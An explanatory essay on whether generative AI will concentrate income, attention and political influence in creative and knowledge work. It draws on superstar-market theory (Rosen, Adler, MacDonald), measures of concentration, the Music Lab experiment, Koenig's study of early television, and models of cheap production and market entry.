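# Will generative AI concentrate income and influence in knowledge and creative work?

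## What it would mean for income and influence to concentrate

In music, publishing and many other creative fields, a few sellers take most of the sales and income, often with products only slightly better than their competitors'. Economists call these superstar markets. Rushton's *S is for superstars* contrasts a plumber, who can do one job at a time, with the violinist Joshua Bell, whose recordings can reach millions of listeners at once.

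Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music, video or code on request. It has made new works very cheap to produce, both in creative fields and in knowledge work such as research, consulting and law. This could spread income among more people, because more of them can afford to make and publish something. It could also concentrate income, because audiences have no more time than before and may choose names they already know. Those who earn more may also gain influence over the laws and company rules that govern AI.

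Digital distribution had already made copying a song or a book almost free, and generative AI now lowers the cost of making the original. Someone can type a description of a song or a picture and receive a finished file without hiring musicians, a studio or an illustrator. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) puts the price of 100,000 words of raw AI text, about the length of a novel, at $3. Training the model further on one author's complete works brought the median total to $81, ranging from $25 to $276 depending on the author. That median is about 0.3% of what the professionally trained writers in the study would charge for a manuscript of the same length. The $81 excludes the human work of turning raw text into a coherent novel, which may well be the larger expense.

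Reports and similar office work show a comparable drop. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, including producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It valued each successful output at the time a human expert had taken multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage, and each failure at zero. The best performer, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced an average of $74.19 of value per task, or $72.27 after subtracting the running cost of about $2. The value is less certain than the cost because another AI model judged which outputs succeeded, and it agreed with human experts in only 23 of 32 comparisons. The $2 covers only computing, not the time a client still has to spend reading and checking the report.

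### Income, attention and political influence

Income is the money a person or company receives over some period. Attention is how much someone is heard, read and cited, and researchers count it in streams, readers, views or citations. Political influence is the ability to shape copyright law, AI regulation, court decisions and the policies that companies adopt under pressure.

Income and influence often rise together. A singer with a large audience sells more tickets, and a company with large profits can pay for more lobbyists. The link is close enough that researchers sometimes use income to measure attention. In *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025) used creators' earnings on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly, to study how unevenly social media platforms distribute attention. Patreon brings creators few new viewers, so earnings there mostly reflect the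 audience a creator has built elsewhere. Using income this way is sensible when better data are missing, but it cannot show whether income and attention have diverged.

Influence and income don't always go together. A scientist whose papers attract thousands of citations receives no payment per citation. Generative AI adds a less familiar case, in which creators keep an income but lose their audience. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) describes this case in a theoretical model. Creators in the model can earn money by selling their own works and by receiving a share of the revenue from AI-generated works in return for letting AI companies train on theirs. As the AI improves, buyers turn away from the creators' own works, but the creators end up better off because their share of the AI revenue grows.

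The result depends on how creators are paid. If each creator's payment reflects how much their data improved the AI, those whose data contribute little may earn too little to keep taking part. Demand for human work can also recover if people must put a lot of effort into prompting the AI to get what they want. The model shows that income and attention can separate in this way, but it provides no evidence of how often they do.

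Political influence is the hardest of the three to measure because it has no natural unit. Spending on lobbying doesn't show whether the lobbying worked, and a law that a company likes may have passed for other reasons. Numbers and organisation can also make up for a lack of money. *Dream machine* (2026), a work of advocacy about AI in the creative industries, argues that creators, audiences, unions, governments and some platform companies have more political influence than their opponents acknowledge. A group can lose income and still influence lawmaking, so evidence about income is not enough to show who has political influence.

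### Who could gain

Three groups stand to gain from cheap creative and knowledge work:

- **Top creators and workers:** the best-paid musicians, authors, illustrators, consultants and programmers.
- **Platforms and rights holders:** the companies between creators and the public. Platforms such as Spotify and Amazon distribute works and help decide which ones people see. A rights holder owns the copyright in a work, and is often a label, publisher or agency and not the person who made it.
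- **AI companies:** the owners of the models that produce the new works, which earn money from subscriptions and usage fees.

Some companies belong to more than one group. Google owns YouTube and also develops the Gemini models.

Income can become less concentrated among musicians while companies take a larger share of the total. Suppose audiences spend $100 on music. Companies keep $40 and musicians receive $60, of which the best-paid tenth of musicians take $30. Later, companies keep $70, and the best-paid tenth take $10 of the remaining $30. The top musicians' share of all musicians' income has fallen from a half to a third. A researcher who looked only at musicians would report that the market had become more equal and would miss the shift of income to companies.

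Economists make the same distinction for whole countries. Jones (2014), in *Pareto and Piketty*, separates inequality within labour income from the division of national income between people who work and people who own capital. He adds that a small fraction of the population holds most wealth, so a shift from labour to capital very likely raises overall inequality. The main worry in *Dream machine* is a shift of this kind, a "transfer of wealth" from many working creatives to a small number of platform shareholders. Strauss and colleagues write that if AI sets off an explosion of new content, people may depend even more on the platforms that filter it, and those platforms may become more dominant.

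### Three measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the top share, which is the part of all income or attention that goes to the people who receive the most. Researchers define the top group either as a fixed number of people, such as the top 100 artists, or as a percentage, such as the top 1%.

The Gini coefficient summarises a whole distribution in one number, from 0 when everyone earns the same to 1 when one person earns everything. It is the average gap in income between all pairs of people, divided by twice the average income. It can also be used to measure how unequally attention is distributed. In *Why Country Music's Top Stars Loom Larger Than in Other Genres* (2026), the data company Luminate calculated Gini coefficients for streams within several genres. It used only the 1,000 most-streamed artists in each, so the figures describe inequality only among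 fairly successful artists.

The Pareto exponent describes the top of the distribution alone. In many markets high incomes thin out in a regular way, which Gabaix (2016), in *Power Laws in Economics*, writes as a formula:

P(X > x) = a / x^ζ

Here P(X > x) is the probability that a randomly chosen person earns more than x, a is a constant that sets the scale, and ζ (zeta) is the Pareto exponent. The formula holds only above some cutoff, since low and middle incomes follow a different pattern. With an exponent of 2, people who earn ten times as much are a hundred times as rare, while with an exponent of 1.5 they are only about 32 times as rare. A lower exponent therefore means more very high earners and more inequality among them. Gabaix gives typical values of 1.5 to 3 for income and about 1.5 for wealth.

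Jones connects the exponent to the top share. If the whole distribution follows the Pareto formula, the share of the top p percent is

(p / 100)^(1 − 1/ζ)

An exponent of 2 gives the top 1% a tenth of all income, and an exponent of 1.5 gives them about 22%.

Researchers report exponents under two conventions. The formula above counts everyone who earns more than x. Other researchers use the density, which describes how many people earn close to x. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that the density has an exponent one higher for the same data. Strauss and colleagues use the density when they report an exponent of about 2 for creators' earnings, which corresponds to about 1 in Gabaix's formula. Mistaking their 2 for Gabaix's exponent would make the top look much less unequal than it is.

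### What happens when newcomers arrive

Cheap production brings in new sellers, many of whom sell nothing, and their entry alone can change a measure of concentration. In a hypothetical market, 1,000 creators earn a total of 10,000. The top 1% is ten creators who earn 300 each, or 30% of the total. The other 990 share the remaining 7,000 equally, which gives them about 7.07 each.

Now suppose 9,000 newcomers arrive and earn nothing. The market has 10,000 creators, so the top 1% is 100 people, made up of the original ten and 90 of those who earn 7.07. Together they take about 36% of all income. Nobody's income has changed, and the top ten still take 30%. The Gini coefficient rises far more, from 0.29 to 0.93.

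The problem in the example gets worse if the newcomers do earn something and their income comes from the 990 creators in the middle, who lose 1,000 between them. This is dilution, in which the number of works grows faster than spending on them, so income per work falls.

| | Before | Newcomers earn nothing | Newcomers take 1,000 from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top ten | 30% | 30% | 30% |
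| Share of the top 1% | 30% | 36% | 35% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Income of each of the 990 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 6.06 |

In the last column, each of the 990 has lost about a seventh of their income. Yet the top 1% share and the Gini coefficient are lower there than in the column where nobody lost income, because the newcomers no longer have zero income. The share of the top ten does not change. The loss appears only in the bottom row, which tracks the original creators.

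If people who earn nothing joined a market with a Pareto tail, the exponent would not change. High earners would make up a smaller share of the larger population, which would lower the constant a, but the share earning above a given income would still fall just as quickly as that income increased. The exponent is therefore useful for measuring inequality among successful creators, but much less useful for judging how everyone else is doing.

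Measuring concentration by a fixed number of top works rather than a fixed percentage of works reversed the result of one study. *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?* (Tan and Netessine, 2013) used about 100 million film ratings that Netflix customers gave between 2000 and 2005 as a stand-in for demand. It tested the journalist Chris Anderson's prediction that the internet would move demand from hits towards the long tail, the many works that each sell very little. The ten most-rated titles' share of ratings fell from 4.39% in 2000 to 2.43% in 2005, which seems to support Anderson, but the share of the top 1% of titles rose from 14.2% to 25.5%. Over those years the number of titles with any ratings grew from 4,470 to 17,768, so the top 1% grew from about 45 titles to about 178.

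Tan and Netessine prefer the percentage because a hit among 500 films differs from a hit among five. But as the worked example shows, newcomers alone can push a percentage up. Tan and Netessine address this objection in the journal version, *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?* (2017), which attributes the rise to a shift in demand rather than to the arrival of many low-selling titles. Greater variety drew demand away from every film, but less from hits than from niche films. A rising top 1% share can therefore reflect a real change in what people choose, but researchers need further evidence to distinguish that from a change in the number of titles.

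If the top ten creators take 30% of income in two successive years, they may be the same ten people, or ten others may have replaced them. If all 1,000 creators in the example took turns at the top at random, each would average about 10 a year over a long enough career, even though the top ten took 30% every year. Comparisons over time can also mislead when people leave the field. When AI output competes with human work, some creators may produce less or leave, an effect known as crowd-out. A researcher who draws a fresh sample of working creators each year misses those who left, and the average income of the rest may rise while many former colleagues have lost their living. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to follow the same people from year to year, including those who stop earning, and state whether their top group is a fixed number or a percentage.

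## Why some markets pay a few people most of the money

The standard explanation of superstar markets comes from the economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper "The Economics of Superstars." Rosen noticed that the leading classical soloists earn far more than those ranked just below them, although most listeners would struggle to tell them apart in a blind test. His model explains how two features of these markets can turn a small difference in talent into a large difference in income. One is imperfect substitution, which means that several mediocre concerts do not replace an excellent one. The other is joint consumption, which means that one performance or text can serve many buyers at little extra cost for each.

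Other economists have since questioned whether stars need to be more talented than their rivals. Some of the best evidence comes from an online music experiment and the early history of American television.

### What buyers pay for quality

Buyers in Rosen's model care about quantity multiplied by quality. A listener who attends n concerts of quality z enjoys n × z units of music. Each concert costs the ticket price p plus a fixed cost s, which is mostly the value of the listener's time. A dull concert takes as much time as a good one, so s is the same for both.

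The full cost of a concert is p + s, and the cost of one unit of quality is (p + s)/z. If one performer offered quality more cheaply than the others, every listener would go to that performer. For several performers to keep an audience, the cost per unit of quality has to be the same for all of them. Calling this common cost v gives the ticket price:

p = vz − s

Suppose v is 1 and s is 0.5. A concert of quality 1.0 then sells for 0.50 and a concert of quality 1.1 for 0.60, so 10% more quality brings a 20% higher price. A concert of quality 0.5 sells for nothing, because the listener's time is worth as much as the concert. Rosen gave the example of a surgeon who saves 10% more lives than other surgeons. Most patients would pay more than 10% extra for that surgeon.

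In *Superstars*, a handbook chapter on the theory, Schulze objects that Rosen assumed this preference for one outstanding performance without explaining it. The fixed cost partly explains the preference, since people with limited time would rather spend it on something good. This explanation is less convincing for a song that plays in the background while the listener does something else.

### How talent becomes income

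A performer with talent q chooses how large an audience m to serve. The performer's income is

(v·h(q,m) − s)m − C(m)

Here h(q,m) is the quality the audience experiences. It rises with talent and may fall as the audience grows, since a concert is less enjoyable from the back of a football stadium. The expression in brackets is the ticket price, and C(m) is the performer's own cost of serving m people, such as extra shows and travel.

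The simplest version leaves out crowding, so that quality equals talent, and sets the cost at C = cm²/2. The number c describes how steeply costs rise with the size of the audience. One more listener costs the performer cm and brings in vq − s. The performer keeps adding listeners until the two are equal, which happens at m = (vq − s)/c. Income is then

(vq − s)² / 2c

With v = 1, s = 0.5 and c = 1, a performer with talent 1.0 earns 0.125 and one with talent 1.1 earns 0.180, so 10% more talent brings 44% more income. The better performer charges 20% more per ticket and also sells 20% more tickets, because the higher price makes it worthwhile to serve more people.

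Economists call this relationship convex, meaning each further step in talent adds more income than the step before. Going from talent 1.0 to 1.1 adds 0.055 to income, and going from 1.1 to 1.2 adds 0.065. A small improvement raises the ticket price for every listener, so it earns more for a performer who already has a large audience.

Much of the effect comes from the listener's time. A 10% increase in talent would bring only 21% more income if s were zero, but 56% more if s rose to 0.6 while v stayed at 1. Rosen expected s to rise as people became richer and their time became more valuable, which would make incomes more unequal even without new technology.

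Recordings, books and films come close to an extreme case of the model, in which serving another person costs nothing and crowding does not occur. The best performer can then serve the whole market. The next-best rival limits that performer's price, because buyers would switch if it went too high. Schulze points out that even a small gap between the two can earn the star a lot, as long as buyers can perceive it, because the star collects it from every buyer. If ten million buyers each value the star's recording at one cent more than the rival's, the star can earn an extra $100,000.

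Real markets have more stars than this extreme case, in which everyone agrees on who is best and each kind of music supports only one singer. Schulze attributes the difference to people's varied tastes and their liking for variety. Rosen left out both by defining each market very narrowly.

### When a larger audience becomes cheaper to reach

Recording and broadcasting reduced c, the cost of reaching more people. In the example, cutting c from 1 to 0.38 while v stays at 1 multiplies every performer's income by about 2.6. The performer with talent 1.1 still earns 44% more than the one with talent 1.0, so lowering c alone does not make incomes more unequal.

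But every performer now serves a larger audience, which greatly increases the supply of music, and competition lowers v, the price of a unit of quality. Suppose v falls to 0.8.

| | Ticket price | Audience | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent 1.0, before | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Talent 1.1, before | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| Talent 1.0, after | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.118 |
| Talent 1.1, after | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.190 |

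The weaker performer's audience grows by more than half, but their income falls because the lower ticket price outweighs the larger audience. The stronger performer's income rises, and the difference between their incomes grows from 44% to 60%. Performers with talent between 0.5 and 0.625 can no longer sell any tickets, so some will leave the profession.

This example assumes the new value of v, which in the full model depends on how much more music people want as it gets cheaper. Both performers would earn more than before if v fell only to 0.85, and less if it fell to 0.75. The weaker loses while the stronger gains only when v ends up between about 0.79 and 0.81. The wider relative gap depends much less on the exact value, because any fall in v cuts the weaker performer's ticket price by a larger fraction.

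Michele Boldrin and David Levine reached a similar conclusion with a different model, summarised in *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement, 2002). In their model, cheaper copying at first raises the pay of all entertainers at the same rate. Further improvements in copying push out the least efficient entertainers, and eventually the star takes the whole market. Stars emerge in this model even under perfect competition, so high pay at the top is not by itself evidence of monopoly.

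In these models the technology makes it cheaper to distribute a performance, whereas generative AI mainly makes it cheaper to create one.

### Stars without greater talent

Rosen assumed that stars are better than their rivals and that buyers know it. The economist Moshe Adler disputed this in 1985. In *Stardom and Talent* (2005), he restates his argument that many artists have enough talent to be stars, but fans concentrate on a few because they want to share a culture with other people.

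The argument starts from the idea that people enjoy art more when they know more about it. Economists call this knowledge "consumption capital." People build it by listening to an artist, discussing the artist with friends, and reading press coverage. Conversation and coverage are easier to find when the artist is popular, so a fan benefits from choosing an artist whom others already follow, even when a less popular one is just as good.

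Luck can decide which artist becomes a star. Suppose listeners choose at random among several equally talented newcomers. One will end up with slightly more fans by chance, which makes that artist a little more rewarding to follow. Other listeners then switch, and the lead grows. Artists also try to create the early lead themselves. Adler mentions authors who buy copies of their own books to reach the bestseller list and musicians who pay disc jockeys to play their records.

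Fans can then mistake popularity for talent. They know the star's work well and the unknown artist's work hardly at all, so the unknown artist seems worse. Fans rarely know both equally well, which a fair comparison would require. This makes the theory difficult to test, because audiences asked who is better may simply name the artist they know better.

Rosen and Adler also disagree about price competition. In Rosen's model, an artist as good as the star could charge slightly less and take over the market. In Adler's, a lower price does not help much, because fans who switched would lose what they share with other fans.

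This difference matters because of a problem that Lex Borghans and Loek Groot found in Rosen's theory in 1998. Adler illustrates it with two listeners and two artists. Both listeners value artist A at $1 and artist B at $2. At first, each artist can serve only one listener and charges the full amount that listener is willing to pay. Then copying becomes free, and B tries to sell to both listeners for $1.50. A can respond by charging 25 cents, which leaves each listener 75 cents better off, compared with 50 cents from B. To keep both listeners, B can charge no more than $1, so B earns $2, the same as before, and A earns nothing.

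B's share of all income has risen from two thirds to 100%, but B earns no more than before. Borghans and Groot concluded that something else must keep audiences loyal to stars, and suggested that people want to watch whoever is known to be the best. Adler replied that the lower price already makes up for A's lower talent, so loyalty makes sense only if listeners also value popularity.

The example is weaker evidence against Rosen than it seems, because both listeners already had an artist before copying arrived. If there had been ten listeners and eight of them had no artist, B could have sold to all ten at $1 each and earned $10. Talent alone can therefore raise top incomes more easily when technology brings in new audiences than when the audience is already fully served.

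Borghans and Groot also objected to Adler that if many artists could become the star, they would all spend money on promotion and use up the rewards. Adler answers that each contender would spend little because the chance of winning is small. With a prize of $1 million and 100 equal contenders, nobody would rationally spend more than $10,000. The winner would keep at least $990,000, and the 99 losers would pay for nearly all the promotion.

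### What early tests could and could not settle

William Hamlen tried to measure talent directly. He compared the record sales of 115 singers between 1955 and 1987 with the harmonic richness of their voices. According to Schulze, singers with better voices sold more, but the percentage differences in sales were much smaller than those in voice quality. Rosen's theory implies the opposite, that small differences in talent become larger differences in success. Schulze doubts that the test is fair, because a rich voice is only part of what makes a rock or folk singer good, and he cites Bob Dylan among his counterexamples.

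Kee Chung and Raymond Cox looked instead at how gold records were distributed among performers between 1958 and 1989. The share of these performers with exactly i gold records closely followed the formula 1/(i(i + 1)). Half had one, a sixth had two, and a tenth had ten or more. This distribution has a Pareto exponent of 1, which makes it very unequal.

The same pattern appears if buyers usually choose a record with a probability proportional to its past sales and occasionally pick one that nobody has bought. Chung and Cox concluded that luck is enough to create stars. Schulze replied that the same distribution could arise if buyers look for quality but have somewhat different tastes and like variety.

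Stronger evidence for luck comes from the Queen Elizabeth piano competition, which Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied in 2003. The organisers assign the order of performance at random, yet the order affects who does well. Pianists who do well go on to more successful careers, so part of that later success must come from something other than talent. Adler suggests that the results help audiences choose the pianists others are listening to.

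### Early success as a signal

Audiences may also treat a prize as information about how good a pianist is. This is closer to the theory in *The Economics of Rising Stars* (MacDonald, 1988), where nobody knows at the start of a career who will perform well. Every artist can give a good or a bad performance, and talent is the probability of giving a good one. Audiences learn about that probability from reviews of earlier performances.

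A hypothetical example shows why reviews are valuable. Half of new performers play well 80% of the time, and the other half play well 20% of the time, so a newcomer has a 50% chance of playing well. Among newcomers whose first performance went well, four in five are the more reliable kind, so the chance that their next performance will be good is 68%. For those whose first performance went badly, it is 32%. Audiences will pay more to see the first group, and the second group has good reason to find other work.

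In MacDonald's model, only young people enter the occupation and only those who succeed stay. The many beginners accept much less than they could earn elsewhere in exchange for a chance at the high income that a few will later receive. Incomes are very unequal at any given moment, but some of the inequality is between people at different stages of a career.

Researchers disagree about whether too many people try to become stars. According to Adler, Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in 1995 that star incomes tempt too many people away from ordinary jobs, while Rosen thought that most people learn their odds quickly and leave. MacDonald's model fits Rosen's view, because performers in it quit after one bad review. People could take many years to learn their odds in creative fields where feedback is slower or less reliable.

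It is hard to distinguish MacDonald's theory from Adler's using ordinary sales data, because under both, early success leads to later success. Hamlen found that voice quality mattered for sales of singles but less for albums, where previous hit singles were important. Schulze thinks this fits MacDonald's theory, since album buyers learn from a hit single that the singer is good. Adler objects that they also learn that the singer is popular.

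### The Music Lab experiment

Researchers usually cannot tell whether a hit song would have been a hit again under slightly different circumstances, because they see events play out only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this by creating several copies of a music market. Their website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by little-known bands. Two experts in popular music checked the list and recognised none of them.

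The experiment had 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults from an American youth website. They could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free. One fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The software placed the others at random in one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads in every world.

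Participants who saw no download counts chose independently, so the researchers used a song's share of downloads in that group as a measure of its quality. If quality alone determined success, the eight worlds would have produced roughly the same hits.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. The second time, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable.

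Visible download counts made success more unequal. In both runs, the Gini coefficient for downloads was higher in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently, and it was higher still when the website sorted songs by popularity. Success also became harder to predict. On average, a song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

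These results count against the simplest form of Rosen's theory, in which a given level of talent leads to a given level of success. Salganik and colleagues call that explanation "incomplete" because some of the inequality came from people influencing one another. The results don't support the purest version of Adler's theory either, since quality still ruled out some outcomes. The experiment also doesn't show why participants followed the crowd. They may have wanted to share other people's tastes, as Adler suggests, or used the counts to find good songs quickly, which is closer to MacDonald's account.

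Comparisons between the two runs are weaker than comparisons within each run. The share of women among participants rose from 36% in the first run to 74% in the second because the researchers recruited from different parts of the youth website, though they doubt that this mattered much. A more serious problem is that when songs are sorted by downloads, people may click on the top song because it is popular or just because it is at the top. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), which describes a later variation on the experiment, notes this problem and cites work by Abeliuk and colleagues, who found that a song's position affected unpredictability more than the popularity information did.

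The objection does not apply to the first run, where positions were random and the counts still increased inequality and unpredictability. But later results are mixed. One replication found no effect of social influence, although it took place in a supervised computer laboratory, where people may choose more carefully than at home.

False popularity can also become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts secretly inverted the download counts shown to 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Most songs moved towards their false ranking over time. But the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole, so apparent popularity did not completely override people's own tastes.

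How much luck matters also depends on how a website uses information about popularity. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a market that lists products by quality and still lets people see what others chose. In that market, social influence helps good products reach an audience, and the outcome is not inherently unpredictable. In practice, it is difficult to measure quality separately from popularity, and recommendation systems have the same problem.

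### Television and the pay of entertainers

The Music Lab measured downloads of free songs, so it cannot show what happens to performers' pay when their potential audience grows. Koenig (2023) studies this in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, using the arrival of television in the United States in the 1940s and 1950s. Before television, a successful entertainer typically played to a few hundred people at a time. In an earlier version of the study, Koenig estimates that a local station nearly tripled top entertainers' audiences.

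Early television stations had to film most shows live and close to the antenna. A new station therefore gave local entertainers a much larger audience, while entertainers in cities without a station saw no such change. The government decided the order in which cities received stations, using criteria such as population size. Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 to compare changes in the pay and employment of entertainers (actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other performers) across 722 local labour markets. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes permanent differences between places and changes that affect the whole country.

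Koenig found that one local television station raised the share of entertainers in the top 1% of American earners by four percentage points, from about 4%. The share between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The share between the 25th and 90th percentiles fell, and the share with low pay rose. Television helped a few entertainers a great deal and left many others worse off, as Rosen's theory predicts.

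Koenig divided the number of top earners by the average number of entertainers across labour markets, rather than by the changing number in each place, so that people leaving the profession would not inflate these shares. The doubling at the top therefore reflects an increase in the number of highly paid entertainers.

The number of jobs for entertainers fell by about 13% in places that could receive a television signal, including places where nobody filmed any shows. This estimate is much less certain than the one for top earners, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 1% to one of more than 20%.

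A pause in licensing let Koenig check whether television was the cause. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission, which licensed the stations, discovered an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years, so several cities that were next in line did not get their stations. If entertainers' pay had been rising in such cities for other reasons, it should have risen there too. Koenig found no such increase, and no fall in employment. In the cities that did get stations, Koenig also found no effect on high-paying occupations unconnected to television, such as medicine and engineering.

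The effect disappeared after the videotape recorder arrived in 1956. Producers could record a show once and broadcast it everywhere, so local stations no longer needed local stars. By 1970, places with early stations no longer had an unusually high share of top-earning entertainers. Koenig describes Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular show on a Los Angeles station, who failed to become famous nationally and by the 1960s was reportedly giving piano lessons. His career shows that people who gain from one expansion of a market can be among those who lose from the next.

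Other explanations seem to account for little of the result. Entertainers moving to cities with stations could explain at most a quarter of it. Television also does not seem to have required a new kind of talent, since about 60% of the television stars Koenig traced to the 1940 census were already in the top tenth of earners.

That last finding fits Rosen's theory, in which television gave the most talented entertainers a larger market. It fits Adler's theory equally well, because entertainers who were well paid in 1940 were probably also well known, and television could have enlarged a lead that began with luck. Koenig's study is strong evidence that larger reach concentrates income, but it was not designed to show whether top earners owed their position to talent or luck.

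### When each theory applies

Rosen's theory applies only where buyers can see differences in quality and cannot make up for lower quality by buying more. In *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), an interview with the American Economic Association, Koenig said that superstar effects do not arise where "two mediocre people can achieve just as much as one very good person". Sellers must also be able to serve many buyers at low cost, as they can with a novel. A highly skilled consultant may still earn a lot, but usually cannot sell one client's report to many others, because their problems are different.

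Adler's theory applies only when people gain something from knowing the same work or artist as others. Music, novels and films often meet this condition. People don't choose a plumber to have something to discuss with friends, so Adler expects equally good plumbers to get equal amounts of work. Stock photographs are probably closer to plumbing, since someone who needs a picture of a handshake for a brochure has little reason to care whether other people know the photographer.

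MacDonald's theory applies where past performance predicts future performance and outsiders can observe that past performance, as they can through concert reviews or published research. It works less well for a junior analyst whose work appears only under the firm's name, because outsiders cannot tell who did the work. The social influence in the Music Lab requires less than any of these theories, because people only need to see what others have chosen before they choose.

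The theories also disagree about what would happen if less talented performers became nearly as good as the best. In the extreme case of Rosen's model, where one performer can serve everyone, the star's income depends on how much better the star is than the nearest rival, so it would fall as that gap closed. In Adler's theory, the stars were never much better than their rivals, so fans would still have the same reasons to follow them.

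## What happens when making a work costs almost nothing

Generative AI makes works cheaper to produce, which mainly helps sellers with small audiences, whereas recording and television helped stars by making it cheaper to reach more people. Suppose a recording costs $10,000 to make. That is one cent per copy for a star who sells a million copies, but $100 per copy for an unknown musician who sells 100. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the star saves about a cent per copy. The unknown musician's cost falls to $1 per copy, so a recording that would have lost money can make a profit.

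Making it cheaper to reach an audience has the opposite effect. A musician with 100 listeners gains little from being able to reach a million, while a star gains a lot, as Koenig found with television.

Cheap production lets more people enter the market and can help weaker sellers catch up with stronger ones. But it can also let stars produce more and make it harder for buyers to find what they want, so it won't necessarily spread income more widely.

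### More people enter

Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, models a market in which buyers have a fixed total amount of attention, A. Each unit of attention earns a seller p, and each of the B sellers pays k to make a product. Buyers can also ignore everything new, an option that attracts as much attention as z products. If all products are equally good, each seller's profit is

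pA/(B + z) − k

Sellers keep entering until profit falls to zero, which happens when the number of sellers, B, equals pA/k − z. Suppose all the attention (pA) is worth $1 million and z is 100. If a product costs $1,000 to make (k), 900 sellers enter and take in $1,000 each. If the cost drops to $100, 9,900 sellers enter and take in $100 each. Eleven times as many sellers together take in only 10% more. A larger audience would not help the average seller either, because newcomers would keep entering until revenue per seller was back at $100.

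Dilution is less severe if additional works bring in some additional demand. In the model in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, by Chaimanowong (2026), revenue per work in a niche is proportional to

(consumers / works)^α

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, four times as many works halve the revenue per work, while the niche as a whole earns twice as much. Chaimanowong also assumes that AI produces some types of work much more than others, so some niches become overcrowded while others have too little.

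Neither formula shows which sellers lose most, because both treat all works in a niche as equally appealing. Catovic then adds differences in quality and assumes that popular products attract new users because they are popular. Average returns still fall, and sales become more concentrated. That result depends on how strongly a product's existing audience attracts new users. If a product with twice the audience attracts more than twice as many new users, its lead keeps growing.

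Catovic notes that the top 1% of revenue-earning publishers on Apple's US App Store take about 94% of revenue. This shows that easy entry and extreme concentration can coexist, but not that one caused the other.

Entry can also get easier in knowledge work. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) argues that AI reduces the expertise people need to enter an occupation, so more of them compete for the same jobs. Wages then depend on whether AI raises workers' productivity enough to offset their skills becoming less scarce.

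Large companies may benefit before newcomers do. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, by Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), models companies that pay a fixed cost to use AI. In the model, large adopters gain market share at first, and smaller adopters take some of it back once AI use is widespread.

### Why more attempts produce more hits

Some newcomers will succeed, but nobody can reliably predict which ones. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) examines what this unpredictability means for recorded music, where the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 as production and distribution became cheaper.

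In their model, a label releases a song if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost. If labels could predict sales perfectly, lower costs would only add songs that sold less than every song already on the market. Because their predictions are poor, some of the songs they would previously have rejected become hits.

Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated demand from digital song sales in 17 countries, then calculated what American consumers would have lost in 2011 without two thirds of that year's new songs. Removing the songs that turned out to be least popular would have cost consumers about $0.5 million. Removing those that had looked least promising beforehand would have cost about $10 million, almost 20 times as much.

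Both amounts are small for a $7 billion market, partly because consumers would still have had more than two million other songs. The ratio depends heavily on how well labels can predict success. Aguiar and Waldfogel's forecast explained about 32% of the variation in the appeal of new songs. With a forecast that explained 43%, the ratio would fall from almost 20 to about 8. Labels may know things about their artists that do not appear in the data, so the true ratio could well be lower than 20.

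If success is unpredictable, some newcomers will take sales from established stars. Aguiar and Waldfogel cite earlier research in which new artists and independent labels made up a growing share of the best-selling new music. This can only happen if listeners find the good songs among the many new releases. The effect also depends on how good the additional works are, and generative AI may change that in a way that cheaper distribution did not.

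### The 100th-best work

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) compares works at the same rank before and after an increase in releases. Suppose, for example, that quality scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100, and about two thirds of works score between 90 and 110. Out of 1,000 releases, the 100th-best scores 112.8.

If releases double and the new works are as good on average, 200 works reach that score and the 100th-best scores 116.4. If average quality falls, the result depends on how much it falls.

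| | 1,000 releases | 2,000 releases, same average | 2,000 releases, average 2 points lower | 2,000 releases, average 5 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the 100th-best work | 112.8 | 116.4 | 114.4 | 111.4 |
| Works scoring at least 112.8 | 100 | 200 | 138 | 75 |

The 100th-best work is better than before as long as the average falls by less than about 3.6 points. A larger increase in releases can make up for a larger fall in the average. With 5,000 releases and an average 5 points lower, the 100th-best work would score 115.5. The best work, however, would probably be no better than before. Reimers and Waldfogel found a similar pattern in books, where the top 200 releases in each category and month did not improve but those ranked below them did.

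Adding poor works to a market cannot by itself make the 100th-best work worse, because the original works are all still there. The outcome in the last column of the table can occur only if existing creators produce worse work or stop producing. Crowd-out therefore matters to buyers as well as to the people who lose their income.

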